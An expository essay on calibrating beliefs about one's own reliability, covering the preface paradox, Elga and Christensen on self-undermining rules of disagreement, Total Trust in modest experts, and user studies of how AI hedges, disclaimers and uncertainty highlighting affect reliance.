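1. Tom has a credence of 0.9 that prices will fall, and he knows that he has it.
2. He is confident of a fall, so he is wrong on this matter only if prices don't fall.
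3. He gives that a credence of 0.1.
4. So he can give a credence of at most 0.1 to being wrong. If he gave it 0.75, he would have to give 0.75 to prices not falling, and his credences in a fall and in no fall would add up to 1.65 instead of 1.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument still works if Tom's knowledge of his own beliefs is good but not perfect. He therefore has to change his mind about prices. If his confident predictions come true only 25% of the time, recalibrating leaves him with a confidence of 0.25 that prices will fall, so he now expects them not to. In Egan and Elga's view, he can then accept that he had been reliably wrong, because this is no longer true of his current beliefs.

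Learning that a faculty is merely unreliable calls for a smaller correction, but even a small correction can make someone much more willing to change their mind later. Egan and Elga's example is a teacher whose memory is getting worse and who believes that a student's name is Sarah. Taking the decline into account lowers his confidence from 99% to 90%. Suppose he then hears someone call her Kate, which is 20 times as likely if her name isn't Sarah. His confidence falls to 31%, whereas it would have fallen only to 83% if he had ignored the decline.

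The Encyclopedia objects that this example shows what happens after the teacher lowers his confidence to 90%, but not why he should lower it. Tom's case has a similar problem. If he can believe only that his past self was reliably wrong, it is hard to see why he should change what he believes now. Roush avoids the problem by separating Tom's belief about prices from his belief about his own record. Tom can coherently think "I'm 90% sure that prices will fall, and claims I'm this sure of come true a quarter of the time." The two thoughts fit together badly, so he should lower his confidence to 25%, but they don't contradict each other. Roush says that if they did, nobody could accept such news and learn from it.

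*Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (Bommarito, 2010) also argues that it can be rational to believe this about oneself, and describes cases in which doing so makes real people more rational. But on both Roush's view and Egan and Elga's, Tom shouldn't stay at 90%. If he says "I'm sure about this, but I'm always wrong about house prices," he has admitted the problem without correcting for it.

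### When beliefs can't all be true

Recalibration can create a conflict between beliefs. Suppose the user with the log is 90% sure that house prices will fall and 80% sure that both house prices and rents will fall. Their 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and their 80% forecasts come true 75% of the time. If they correct each number separately, they will give a 70% chance to a fall in prices and a 75% chance to a fall in both, but a fall in both can't be more likely than a fall in prices.

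The log gives one average rate for all the claims the user made at a given level of confidence, so it doesn't account for the connection between these two claims. The user could correct the first number and then work out the second from it. If they think there is a 90% chance that rents will fall given that prices do, the chance that both will fall is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63.

A correct report of inconsistency shows that at least one belief is false, but not which one. Suppose an AI assistant tells Tom that three of his beliefs are inconsistent: that prices will fall next year, that rents will fall if prices do, and that rents won't fall. The assistant is right, but Tom could restore consistency by giving up any one of the three, and logic alone doesn't determine which one he should give up.

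Tom can at least work out how much his beliefs have to change. His doubt about each belief is 1 minus his credence. If a set of claims can't all be true, his doubts must add up to at least 1, because at least one of the claims is certain to be false. If he is 80% sure of each of the three claims, his doubts add up to 0.6, so he has to add at least another 0.4. He could lower one belief to 40%, or all three to about 67%. The choice should depend on the evidence for each belief. If he read about the number of new flats last week but has only a vague idea of how rents respond to prices, his belief about how rents respond is the obvious one to lower first.

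Sometimes a person whose beliefs are inconsistent doesn't need to change them. Suppose an author has carefully checked each of the 300 sentences in her book and believes them all. She also believes that the book contains an error, since nearly all such books do. These beliefs can't all be true. Yet if she is 99% sure of each sentence and the errors are independent, the chance that every sentence is true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she should be about 95% sure that the book contains an error. When claims can't all be true, a person's doubts about them should add up to at least 1. Her doubts about the sentences alone add up to 3, so her credences pass this test.

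Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after the apology for remaining errors that authors often put in a preface. An assistant that reported the inconsistency would be correct. But if the author stopped believing all 300 sentences, she would lose about 297 true beliefs to get rid of 3 false ones. If she stopped believing that the book contains an error, she would be overconfident. She does best to leave her beliefs as they are and correct errors as she finds them. An inconsistency among three beliefs means that at least one deserves real doubt, but an inconsistency among hundreds may mean only that the person knows they are fallible.

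People who have to resolve an inconsistency often change more than they need to. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 62, 60 and 60 people. In each problem, participants read at least one general rule, such as that people find it hard to concentrate when they are worried, and a fact about a particular case. They then read new information that conflicted with what they had been given, for example that someone was worried and concentrated without difficulty.

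In the first experiment, people explained the conflict in their own words. Of the explanations that the researchers could classify, 83% implied changing or dropping a rule rather than the fact. In the second, people received an explanation from a source described as trustworthy and said how they would revise the statements. Of their revisions, 86% went beyond changing the fact. The third experiment replaced each general rule with several specific statements, so the researchers could count the changes. People made more changes than they needed to in 67% of cases. They made 2.14 changes on average in the simplest problems, where one was enough, and 3.81 in the most complex, where two were enough.

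Vasileiou and colleagues call these revisions "non-minimal", but that doesn't make them mistakes. In the first two experiments, the label depends on the assumption that a rule contains more information than a fact, and the researchers acknowledge that a standard theory of belief revision allows people to drop either. It seems more sensible to decide that worry interferes with concentration except in people who cope well with it than to deny that the person was worried. The researchers also supplied the statements, rather than using participants' own beliefs, and asked participants to accept the new information. People may be more reluctant to revise views they have held for years.

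The second and third experiments are still relevant to anyone whose assistant points out an inconsistency and explains it in the same message. An explanation can make one way of resolving the conflict seem like the only one. Tom could ask the assistant to list every belief he might give up, and what would follow from giving up each, before he asks which it would choose. He should also consider whether the assistant has misunderstood him, since there is no inconsistency if he said only that rents might not fall.

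### Where a belief came from

An assistant may also tell Tom, "You expect prices to fall because of your upbringing." His parents lost their house in a crash, and he grew up hearing that property prices always collapse in the end. Even if the assistant is right, it isn't obvious that he should be less confident that prices will fall.

Schechter asks what someone should do on learning that a belief partly depends on an irrelevant factor, meaning one unrelated to the belief's truth or to the person's evidence for it. Schechter is responding to Adam Elga. "Lucky to be Rational", Elga's paper, defends a very different view from the intuitive answer that the person should hold the belief less strongly because it doesn't reflect the evidence alone.

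Upbringing isn't always an irrelevant factor. Tom also learned from his parents that seven times eight is 56. They would have taught him something else if it weren't true, so learning it from them is evidence for it. But they would have warned him about property whether or not prices were going to fall next year, so their warnings aren't evidence about next year's prices.

If Tom has been treating his parents' warnings as evidence, he should remove the confidence they added. Suppose the number of new flats and the level of interest rates justify a 55% credence that prices will fall. Tom has counted the warnings as twice as likely if prices are about to fall as if they aren't, which raised his credence to about 71%. He should have counted them as equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), so he should go back to 55%. He has no reason to go lower, because learning that a belief has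 a poor source isn't evidence that the belief is false.

His upbringing may also have affected how he judges the other evidence. If he reads every article that predicts a crash and skims the rest, the 55% is in doubt too, and his position is more like Aisha's. Katia Vavova and Christensen distinguish two principles that might apply, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under the first, people should revise a belief unless they have good independent reason to trust their judgement. Under the second, they should revise it only if they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Vavova and Christensen argue that the first leads to scepticism and the second avoids it.

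The second principle also limits what follows from the common argument that a person raised in another community might well have had different religious or moral beliefs. Some philosophers think that realising this can give someone reason to doubt that their beliefs are rational. But Elga argues, in a discussion of disagreement, that such doubts can affect particular moral beliefs but not all of them at once, because someone who set every moral belief aside would have too little left to judge whether those beliefs were reliable.

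Tom's question is easier because he can compare his forecasts with what happened. In Roush's account, knowing the cause of someone's unreliability can help them estimate how unreliable they are, but once they have the estimate, the cause doesn't affect how they should correct for it. If Tom's forecasts about house prices have come true about as often as he expected, his upbringing has done little to make them unreliable. If he has been too pessimistic, he should correct for that whether the cause is his parents, his brother or the newspapers he reads.

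A claim about a belief's origin is harder to use when there is no such record, as with many moral and religious beliefs. An assistant can plausibly trace almost any opinion to someone's childhood. Tom can test this by describing the same childhood in a new conversation, but saying that he expects prices to rise. If the assistant attributes that belief to his upbringing too, perhaps by saying he is rebelling against his parents' fears, its original explanation was hardly evidence of anything.

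## When the advisor says to trust it less

Suppose the assistant that read the log of 200 forecasts adds a warning to its report: "I'm not very good at this, so don't give my reading much weight." The user has trusted the assistant so far, so they have reason to believe the warning and trust the assistant less. But once they trust the assistant less, they have less reason to believe its warning, and so less reason to have lowered their trust. If they raise their trust again, they again have more reason to believe the warning.

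Philosophers have met the same puzzle in theories about how to form beliefs, because some of those theories seem to recommend their own rejection.

### The magazine that recommends its rival

Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary case about two consumer magazines. *Consumer Reports* tells readers to buy only toaster X, while a rival tells them to buy only toaster Y. *Consumer Reports* also tells readers to follow the rival's ratings instead of its own. Its advice is inconsistent, because following all of it would mean buying only X and also only Y.

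Elga thinks the same is true of methods for forming beliefs. He argues against the conciliatory view of disagreement, which holds that people should move towards the opinion of an equally able and well-informed person who disagrees with them. Able philosophers disagree about this view, so its followers should become less confident in it. They should then move less towards the other person's opinion in other disagreements, such as those about house prices, than the view requires.

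Elga rejects the conciliatory view but defends a restricted version, on which people should adjust their views when others disagree with them about most subjects, but not about how to respond to disagreement. He argues that any fundamental method, meaning one that no other method governs, has to make this kind of exception for itself.

The exception looks like special pleading. Elga imagines *Consumer Reports* rating itself the best consumer magazine for 28 years in a row, until a reader complains that the editors are rigorous about toasters and cars but not about magazines. The editors can answer that they have no choice, because they can't present their ratings as good while telling readers that a rival's conflicting ratings are better.

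This answer shows the magazine is consistent, but it makes the top rating worthless as evidence. If *Consumer Reports* would have rated itself first whether it was good or bad, the rating has a likelihood ratio of 1. For the same reason, an AI assistant's general assurance that its advice is worth following is not evidence that it is.

An assistant is not its user's fundamental method, though, because the user can judge it by its record and compare it with other sources. Elga's argument therefore restricts an assistant less than it restricts a fundamental method. The assistant contradicts itself only if it gives an answer and also tells the user to follow a source that gives a different one. If it says that a train ticket is deductible but that the official guidance is more reliable, the freelancer can read and follow the guidance.

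### Objections to the exception

Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, points out that Elga's argument needs an extra assumption. Someone who lost confidence in the conciliatory view could still follow it exactly, and would then receive no conflicting advice. The conflict arises only if doubting a rule should also make a person rely on it less. Christensen, who is sympathetic to the conciliatory view, accepts this assumption. The view's main appeal depends on a similar idea, that people should be less sure of a conclusion when they have reason to think they reasoned badly.

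He also argues that Elga's argument would rule out far too much. Suppose someone thinks about a hard question for ten minutes and reaches a conclusion, then learns that many people, most of them smarter, have studied it at length and independently reached the opposite conclusion. It seems undeniable that this person should become less confident. But many smart people could in principle reject the rule requiring this, so Elga's argument counts against that rule too. It also counts against the rule that people should doubt an opinion on learning that someone brainwashed them into holding it.

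Making an exception for the rule is also a problem, because someone who accepts Elga's restricted view reached it by the same fallible reasoning as their other philosophical opinions. To remain certain of it when better philosophers disagree, they would have to believe that they are unusually reliable on this one topic or that they got lucky, and Christensen finds neither believable.

In *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, Weatherson (2013) calls the exception "back to front". In his example, everyone knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. One person says that makes four pieces of fruit and another says five. Two more people disagree about how the first two should respond to each other. On Elga's view, the person who correctly says four should become less confident, but the person with the correct theory of disagreement should not. Yet it is much easier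 to be sure that two and two make four than that a theory of disagreement is correct.

The doubts might at least settle down. Christensen imagines Connie, who is 99% sure of the conciliatory view until she meets an equally able philosopher who is just as sure that it is wrong. She drops to about 50%. But now she thinks there is an even chance that she should have ignored him, so she moves to about 75%, halfway between 50% and her original 99%. That makes her more inclined to give ground, so she moves back to about 62%, and so on. According to Christensen, the philosopher Matt Weiner showed that someone who starts out certain can stop at two-thirds, because c = 2/3 solves the equation

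c = c × 0.5 + (1 − c) × 1.

Here c is Connie's confidence in the conciliatory view, which recommends 0.5, while the opposing view recommends staying at 1. Christensen still finds the result odd, because the more likely Connie thinks the conciliatory view is, the more this reasoning lowers her confidence in it.

Weatherson doesn't think this kind of compromise can save the version of the view on which people should move exactly halfway. In his example, Apollo is 70% sure that an injured baseball star will play, and an equally well-informed friend is 30% sure. Under the halfway rule, Apollo should move to 50%. But if he thinks there's an even chance that he should follow the rule and an even chance that he should stay at 70%, the natural compromise is 60%, which breaks the rule. Weatherson concluded that people should give up the rule, although he later came to see his argument as an objection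 to one motivation for it rather than to the rule itself.

Christensen's own solution is to accept that good principles can conflict, as he does in the case of Aisha, the pilot who may be short of oxygen. People should take evidence of their own mistakes seriously and should also keep their beliefs in line with what they think the evidence supports. When the evidence of a mistake concerns those principles themselves, a person may be unable to satisfy both, but Christensen thinks this doesn't show that either is wrong.

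He admits that, on this solution, no simple formula will describe what it is rational to believe, and the best response may even break the laws of probability. For example, if an expert logician wrongly tells someone that a logical truth isn't one, the best response may be to become less than certain of it. But the solution suits a fallible user better than Elga's exception, which would have people remain certain of some of their hardest judgements.

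### Three kinds of warning

The problem with *Consumer Reports* arises because its recommendation also applies to its own advice about the same toaster. Most warnings an assistant might give about its own advice are narrower.

"Don't rely on me about foreign income" is easy to follow, because the freelancer can take those questions to her accountant and keep asking the assistant about train tickets. The warning could also be useful, since she has only two past answers about foreign income to judge the assistant by. It doesn't tell her to distrust the warning itself, because the warning is about the assistant, not foreign income. A warning about a single subject would undermine itself only if that subject included the warning, as in "Don't rely on what I say about my own reliability."

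The advice "give me less weight" can be consistent even when it applies to itself. When the freelancer was 60% sure that her ticket was deductible, a "no" from an assistant with 80% accuracy lowered her credence to 27%. Suppose the assistant now adds that it is right only 70% of the time, on every subject. If she simply accepts this, the likelihood ratio of the "no" becomes 0.3/0.7, and her credence becomes 39%.

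She might reasonably apply the warning's 70% figure to the warning itself, giving it a 70% chance of being right and assuming 80% accuracy if it is wrong. The assistant's expected accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.73, and her credence in the deduction is 36%. Her doubts about the warning make the correction smaller but don't cancel it. She has no reason to repeat the adjustment, because the 36% already accounts for the chance that the warning is wrong.

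"Ignore everything I say" is different, because the freelancer can't take the assistant's word as a reason to ignore everything it says. If she obeys, she has to ignore the warning too, and then it gives her no reason to ignore the rest. If she goes back to relying on the assistant, she is relying on the warning again, which tells her to stop.

"Ignore everything else I say" avoids the contradiction by making an exception for itself, as Elga's restricted view does. Christensen's objection then applies, because the user needs a reason to think this sentence is more reliable than the others. There may be such a reason if, for example, the developer added the sentence after a separate test found a fault.

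A warning may be evidence even if nobody can obey it. Suppose an assistant malfunctions in 1% of conversations, and it writes "Ignore everything I say" in 10% of those and 0.01% of the rest. Anyone who sees the message should stop relying on the assistant, because there is about a 91% chance that it is malfunctioning. They can conclude this without taking the assistant's word for anything, because they are treating the message as a symptom, like slurred speech.

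### Deferring to an advisor that doubts itself

An advisor can also doubt itself without warning anyone. Philosophers call an advisor modest if it is not certain that its own opinions are the ones to defer to. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) work out what it means to defer to such an advisor.

Suppose the freelancer thinks there is a 50% chance that a tax rule about home offices changed this year. An accountancy firm gives cases under the new rule to Priya and cases under the old rule to Mark. Priya is 90% sure that the rule changed, and Mark is 80% sure that it didn't. The freelancer knows all this but doesn't know which rule applies, and she wants to defer to whichever specialist is responsible for her case. Both specialists are modest, since Priya thinks there is a 10% chance that the case belongs to Mark, and Mark thinks there is a 20% chance that it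 belongs to Priya.

The best-known principle of deference is Reflection. Under Reflection, someone who learns what the expert's credences are should adopt them:

P(q | the expert's credences are ρ) = ρ(q)

Here P is the user's probability and ρ is a particular set of credences. If the freelancer learns that the responsible specialist is 90% sure the rule changed, Reflection requires her to be 90% sure too. But only Priya is 90% sure, and Priya is responsible only if the rule changed, so the laws of probability require the freelancer to be 100% sure. The same conflict arises with any modest expert. On the assumption that Priya is the expert, the freelancer must be certain that Priya is the expert, but Priya herself is not certain. So nobody can satisfy Reflection and also think that the expert might be modest.

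Under New Reflection, a popular repair, the user adopts the credences the expert would have after learning that they themselves are the expert. If Priya learned that the case was hers, she would become certain that the rule had changed, which is what the freelancer should believe on learning the same thing.

However, New Reflection also allows deference to someone the user knows to be wrong. Suppose Priya is only 20% sure that the rule changed, and Mark is 80% sure. Then the responsible specialist always gives an 80% chance to the wrong answer. But if either of them learned that the case was theirs, they would know which rule applied, and so would the freelancer if she learned the same thing. Their informed opinions would match hers, which satisfies New Reflection. In an even £1 bet on the rule, the specialist would be certain to lose £1, while the freelancer could expect to break even by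 picking a side herself.

Dorst and colleagues propose a principle between the two, which they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any number t:

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

Here E is the user's estimate, the average of the possible values weighted by how likely the user thinks each one is. A credence counts as an estimate of a quantity that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Under the principle, if the user learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, the user's own estimate should also be at least t. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least".

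When Priya is 90% sure that the rule changed and Mark is 20% sure, the freelancer satisfies Total Trust. If she learns that the responsible specialist's credence is at least 90%, the case must be Priya's, and the freelancer's credence rises to 100%. If she learns only that it is at least 20%, she learns nothing new and stays at 50%, which is above 20%. When Priya is 20% sure and Mark is 80% sure, Total Trust fails. If the freelancer learns that the specialist's credence is at least 80%, the case must be Mark's and the rule didn't change, so her credence falls to 0%.

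| Priya's credence in a change | Mark's credence in a change | Reflection | New Reflection | Total Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| 20% | 80% | Fails | Holds | Fails |

A further result is that a self-doubting expert is worth deferring to only if each possible expert's opinion is a weighted average of what they would think if they knew they were the expert and what the other possible experts think. Self-doubt can therefore move an expert towards the others' opinions, but not past them. Priya's 90% passes because it lies between Mark's 20% and the 100% she would reach if she learned that the case was hers. If she were 20% sure and Mark were 80% sure, she would fail, because 20% doesn't lie between 80% and 100%. The user's own opinion also has to be a weighted average of the possible experts' opinions, as the freelancer's 50% is when Priya is at 90% and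 Mark is at 20%.

### Letting the advisor decide

Dorst and colleagues prove that a user has Total Trust in an expert exactly when, for every possible decision, the user expects to do at least as well by letting the expert decide as by deciding alone.

Suppose claiming for a home office gains the freelancer £100 if the rule changed and costs her £400 if it didn't. She should claim only if the chance that it changed is above 80%. At 50%, she wouldn't claim, so deciding alone gains her nothing. Priya, at 90%, would claim, and Mark, at 20%, would not. If the freelancer lets the responsible specialist decide, she gains £100 half the time and never loses anything, for an average gain of £50.

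If a wrong claim cost £1,500, Priya's modesty would lead her to turn down a claim that was in fact correct, because 90% wouldn't be high enough. But the freelancer would have turned it down too, so she would be no worse off for letting Priya decide.

The principle has to cover estimates of every quantity, not only probabilities. Dorst and colleagues show this with an example with three possible cases, in which the user passes the corresponding test for every probability, including conditional ones. The table adds a bet that pays £29 in case 1 and loses £3 in case 2 and £13 in case 3.

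| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 17% | 56% | 27% | −£0.26 |
| Expert, if case 1 is true | 45% | 10% | 45% | £6.90 |
| Expert, if case 2 is true | 15% | 70% | 15% | £0.30 |
| Expert, if case 3 is true | 30% | 10% | 60% | £0.60 |

The expert would take the bet whichever case was true, but the user expects to lose money on it. So the user would not let the expert make this decision, despite trusting the expert's probabilities. Total Trust gives the right result because the expected value of the bet is an estimate, and the user knows that the expert's estimate is at least £0.30 while the user's own estimate is below zero.

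Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure counts as reasonable here if people always expect their own estimate to score better than any other particular number. The Brier score is one such measure, but expecting the expert to have a better Brier score isn't enough. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which a user expects this on every claim but doesn't have Total Trust in the expert.

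These proofs assume finitely many possibilities and an expert who has an exact probability for each. They also assume that the expert chooses based on the user's gains and losses. If the firm earned a fee for every claim it filed, the freelancer shouldn't let Priya decide, even if her estimates were excellent.

### A forecaster worth following but not copying

Total Trust in its full form covers every question, and few advisors deserve that. Most people would let a weather forecaster decide whether they take an umbrella, but not whether they change jobs. Dorst and colleagues find that when trust is limited to one question, a user can totally trust an expert without adopting the expert's credences, even if the expert isn't modest at all.

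For example, a user has compared a forecaster's predictions with the weather on 100 days and expects the same pattern to continue:

| Forecast chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 75% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 25% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 0% |

When the forecaster says 75%, the user should think there is a 70% chance of rain, so Reflection fails. But if the user learns only that the forecast is at least 75%, the chance is 38/50, or 76%, which satisfies Total Trust. Total Trust holds for the other forecasts too.

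Now suppose the user holds an outdoor event every day. Hiring a tent costs £72 and saves £100 if it rains, so it is worth hiring one when the chance of rain is above 72%. Without a forecast, the chance is 50%, so the user never hires a tent. If the forecaster decides, she hires a tent on the 50 days when she says 75% or 100%. It rains on 38 of those days, so she saves £3,800 and spends £3,600. The user is therefore £200 better off letting her decide than deciding without her.

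The user can do better still by hearing the forecast first. If they read her 75% as 70%, they hire a tent only on the 10 days when she says 100%, which gains £280. So even if an advisor is better than the user, the user may be able to improve on what it says. Dorst and colleagues proved the link between trust and expected accuracy for a single quantity, but left part of the link with decisions on a single question as a conjecture.

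### Why not just correct the answer?

If the forecaster knows that events she gives a 75% chance happen 70% of the time, it seems she should say 70%. A warning such as "75%, but I'm a little overconfident" leaves each listener to guess the size of the correction. One might guess 70% and another 60%, and a £65 tent is worth hiring at 70% but not at 60%. If she says 70% and still adds the warning, her listeners may correct the number a second time.

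This is a good objection to many warnings, and an advisor that can correct its answer generally should. Weatherson has an example that might seem to show that correction never ends. He imagines someone who judges baseball games well but is slightly overconfident. If their credence is x, the credence they should have is

y = x + sin(2πx)/50.

At 75%, the formula gives 73%. Putting 73% back into the formula gives 71%, and repeating the process eventually leads to 50%. Only 0%, 50% and 100% stay the same when corrected. Weatherson points out that it would be absurd to allow only those three answers about a game in which the home team is much stronger. He concludes that a judgement can be reasonable even if correcting it again would change it. An advisor, like a user who recalibrates a forecast, should correct the original judgement only once.

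Some advisors, however, can't make the correction. An assistant that copies 300 figures from receipts with 99% accuracy will get about three wrong, and it can't fix them because it doesn't know which they are. It can still warn the user that about three of the figures are probably wrong, so the user knows to check the list before relying on it for anything important. Similarly, an advisor that answers "yes" or "no" can't express less confidence without adding something to the answer.

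The assistant may also lack a fact that the user has. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that a freelancer's train ticket is deductible if she travelled to see a client, and a 10% chance if she didn't. It thinks there is a 70% chance that she did, so its best single answer is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. She knows she was seeing a client, so she would learn much more from "80% if you were seeing a client, 10% if you weren't" than from either "59%" or "59%, but I could be wrong."

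Sometimes the assistant's estimate is right, but readers think the assistant is more confident than it is. If it writes "probably" to mean 70% and most people read that as 85%, giving the number would solve the problem. If it gives only a long, fluent explanation, a warning could offset the extra confidence that Steyvers and colleagues found people place in longer answers. How people respond to such warnings needs to be tested.

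A confidence figure also can't show whether other people would get the same wrong answer. Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant about the same tax rule, and it correctly tells each of them that its answer has a 95% chance of being right. If they all get the same answer, there is a 5% chance that all 10,000 are wrong, which matters a great deal to a tax authority or a firm that gives the assistant to all its staff.

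It matters to individual users too. The freelancer might start at 50% and move to 95% after the assistant says "yes". If a friend also got a "yes" and she treated the two answers as independent, her credence would rise to 99.7%. But if the friend had asked the same assistant, it should stay at about 95%. The assistant would prevent this mistake by telling her, "Anyone who asks me this will probably get the same answer."

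The assistant that read the log should also give specific reasons why its reading may be wrong, because the user can't check a general disclaimer like "I'm not very good at this." If it says that it may have miscounted, or that it couldn't tell which forecasts were about work, the user can recount or say which ones were.

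## What warnings do to users' reliance

A warning can make people rely on an AI less without making them better at judging when to rely on it. Suppose a user and an assistant disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the assistant is right on 70 of them. With no warning, the user follows 60 of the 70 right answers and 24 of the 30 wrong ones, and so is right on 66 questions. One warning makes the user follow a quarter fewer of each, or 45 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and the user is then right on only 57 questions. Another warning leads the user to follow 58 of the right answers and only 12 of the wrong ones, and the user is then right on 76.

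Both warnings would look successful in a study that counted only how many wrong answers people accepted. To tell the warnings apart, researchers also have to measure how many right answers people accept.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured both in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Three groups also saw an AI's answers, half of them wrong, adapted from what Microsoft's Copilot in Bing produced in July 2023. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

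People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no hedges (75% versus 81%) and got more questions right (73% versus 64%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. People who had no AI got 74% right, but that is weak evidence about AI in general because this one was wrong half the time.

An exploratory analysis separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. For people without the AI, the table shows how often their answers happened to match the AI's.

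| | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 35% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 52% |

So the first-person hedges seem to have improved people's reliance as well as reducing it. This is surprising, because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was right. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

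A hedge like this is useful only if enough of the hedged answers are wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by about 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong, so it helps on average only if more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. Both thresholds are rough, because they come from small differences in an exploratory analysis. But if an assistant is right 95% of the time and hedges at random, only about 5% of its hedged answers will be wrong, which is well below either threshold, and its hedges would probably do more harm than good. For its hedges to help, it would have to use them on answers that are much more likely than usual to be wrong.

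The choice of words matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people would rely on an answer introduced by various phrases:

| Phrase | Share who would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

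The percentages are all multiples of four, as they would be with 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is not. Someone who ignores an answer 96% of the time because it begins with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" treats it as almost worthless, though an assistant might use that phrase for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Kim and colleagues' hedges had a far weaker effect, perhaps because a full answer with links followed each one.

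### The same disclaimer on every answer

Most chatbots permanently display a notice that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared such a notice with two more elaborate warnings. In the study, 400 people each answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was right on half the logic questions.

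One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw each piece of advice followed by a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem, because the AI might not know the full context. A third saw the advice with the words the model had been less sure of highlighted in red or pink. A fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so that people had to work out what it recommended.

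The table shows results for the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The last column is the first rate divided by the second, so higher is better.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

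All three warnings reduced how often people followed wrong advice. The highlighting and the unstated answer also seemed to reduce how often people followed right advice, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer raised the ratio by a statistically significant amount.

This is weak evidence that a disclaimer is the best warning. The p-value was 0.04, and the researchers made 12 comparisons of this ratio with the control group's across the two tasks, so one result of that size could easily be luck. None of the warnings improved the ratio for the jars, and final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups. When the advice on the jars left out the final calculation, many people ignored it, and the share who moved at all towards advice that would have helped them fell from 91% to 67%.

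On the logic questions, people's confidence also rose more when they followed bad advice or rejected good advice than when they followed good advice or rejected bad advice. Among people who followed the AI's advice, only those who saw the disclaimer gained significantly less confidence from bad advice than from good advice.

Each person saw the disclaimer only four times. The researchers suspect that its effect would fade with daily use, as people learn to ignore a warning that keeps appearing when nothing is wrong.

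### Marking the doubtful parts

Long answers usually contain several claims, some less reliable than others, and marking the less reliable ones ought to help more than a general warning. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, May 2026) reports a test of this with 192 people in four groups of 48. Everyone answered eight hard medical questions with the help of fixed answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong, and could follow links or search the web.

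The first group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer with its words highlighted in red, with darker red for more uncertain words.

| | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Final accuracy |
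|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Diagram of claims | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Coloured words | 73% | No significant change | No significant change | 65% |

People who saw coloured words agreed with the AI more often, and those who saw the diagram did much less of their own checking. The single score affected neither agreement nor checking. Both the diagram and the single score made people less confident in their final answers, but none of the displays made those answers more accurate.

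People relied on the model more when words were coloured, but they were no better at accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Perhaps they assumed that any words not marked red were safe to trust. The colours don't track errors well enough to justify that inference, because they show the probability the model assigned to each word, and a model can assign high probability to the words of a false claim.

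The diagram is harder to judge. People who used it checked less and were about as accurate as everyone else, so the checks they skipped seem unlikely to have helped much on these questions. One participant reported checking answers carefully and being very confident in them, but got half wrong. On questions that a quick search would settle, the same display could seriously reduce accuracy by discouraging checks. The three displays also differed in their uncertainty measures and appearance, so the results can't be attributed to the level of detail alone.

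A tool called U-Lens ranks a short list of doubtful details in an AI-written text, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it. Mei, Liu and colleagues (*U-Lens*, July 2026) had 18 people review long AI-written texts, with enough credits for five checks on each. Every participant used U-Lens for one text and, for another, a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support.

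With U-Lens, people wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on text with no errors, compared with 1.75 with the simpler display. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They correctly judged whether the checked claims were accurate 72.5% of the time instead of 62.5%, but with so few participants that difference was not significant.

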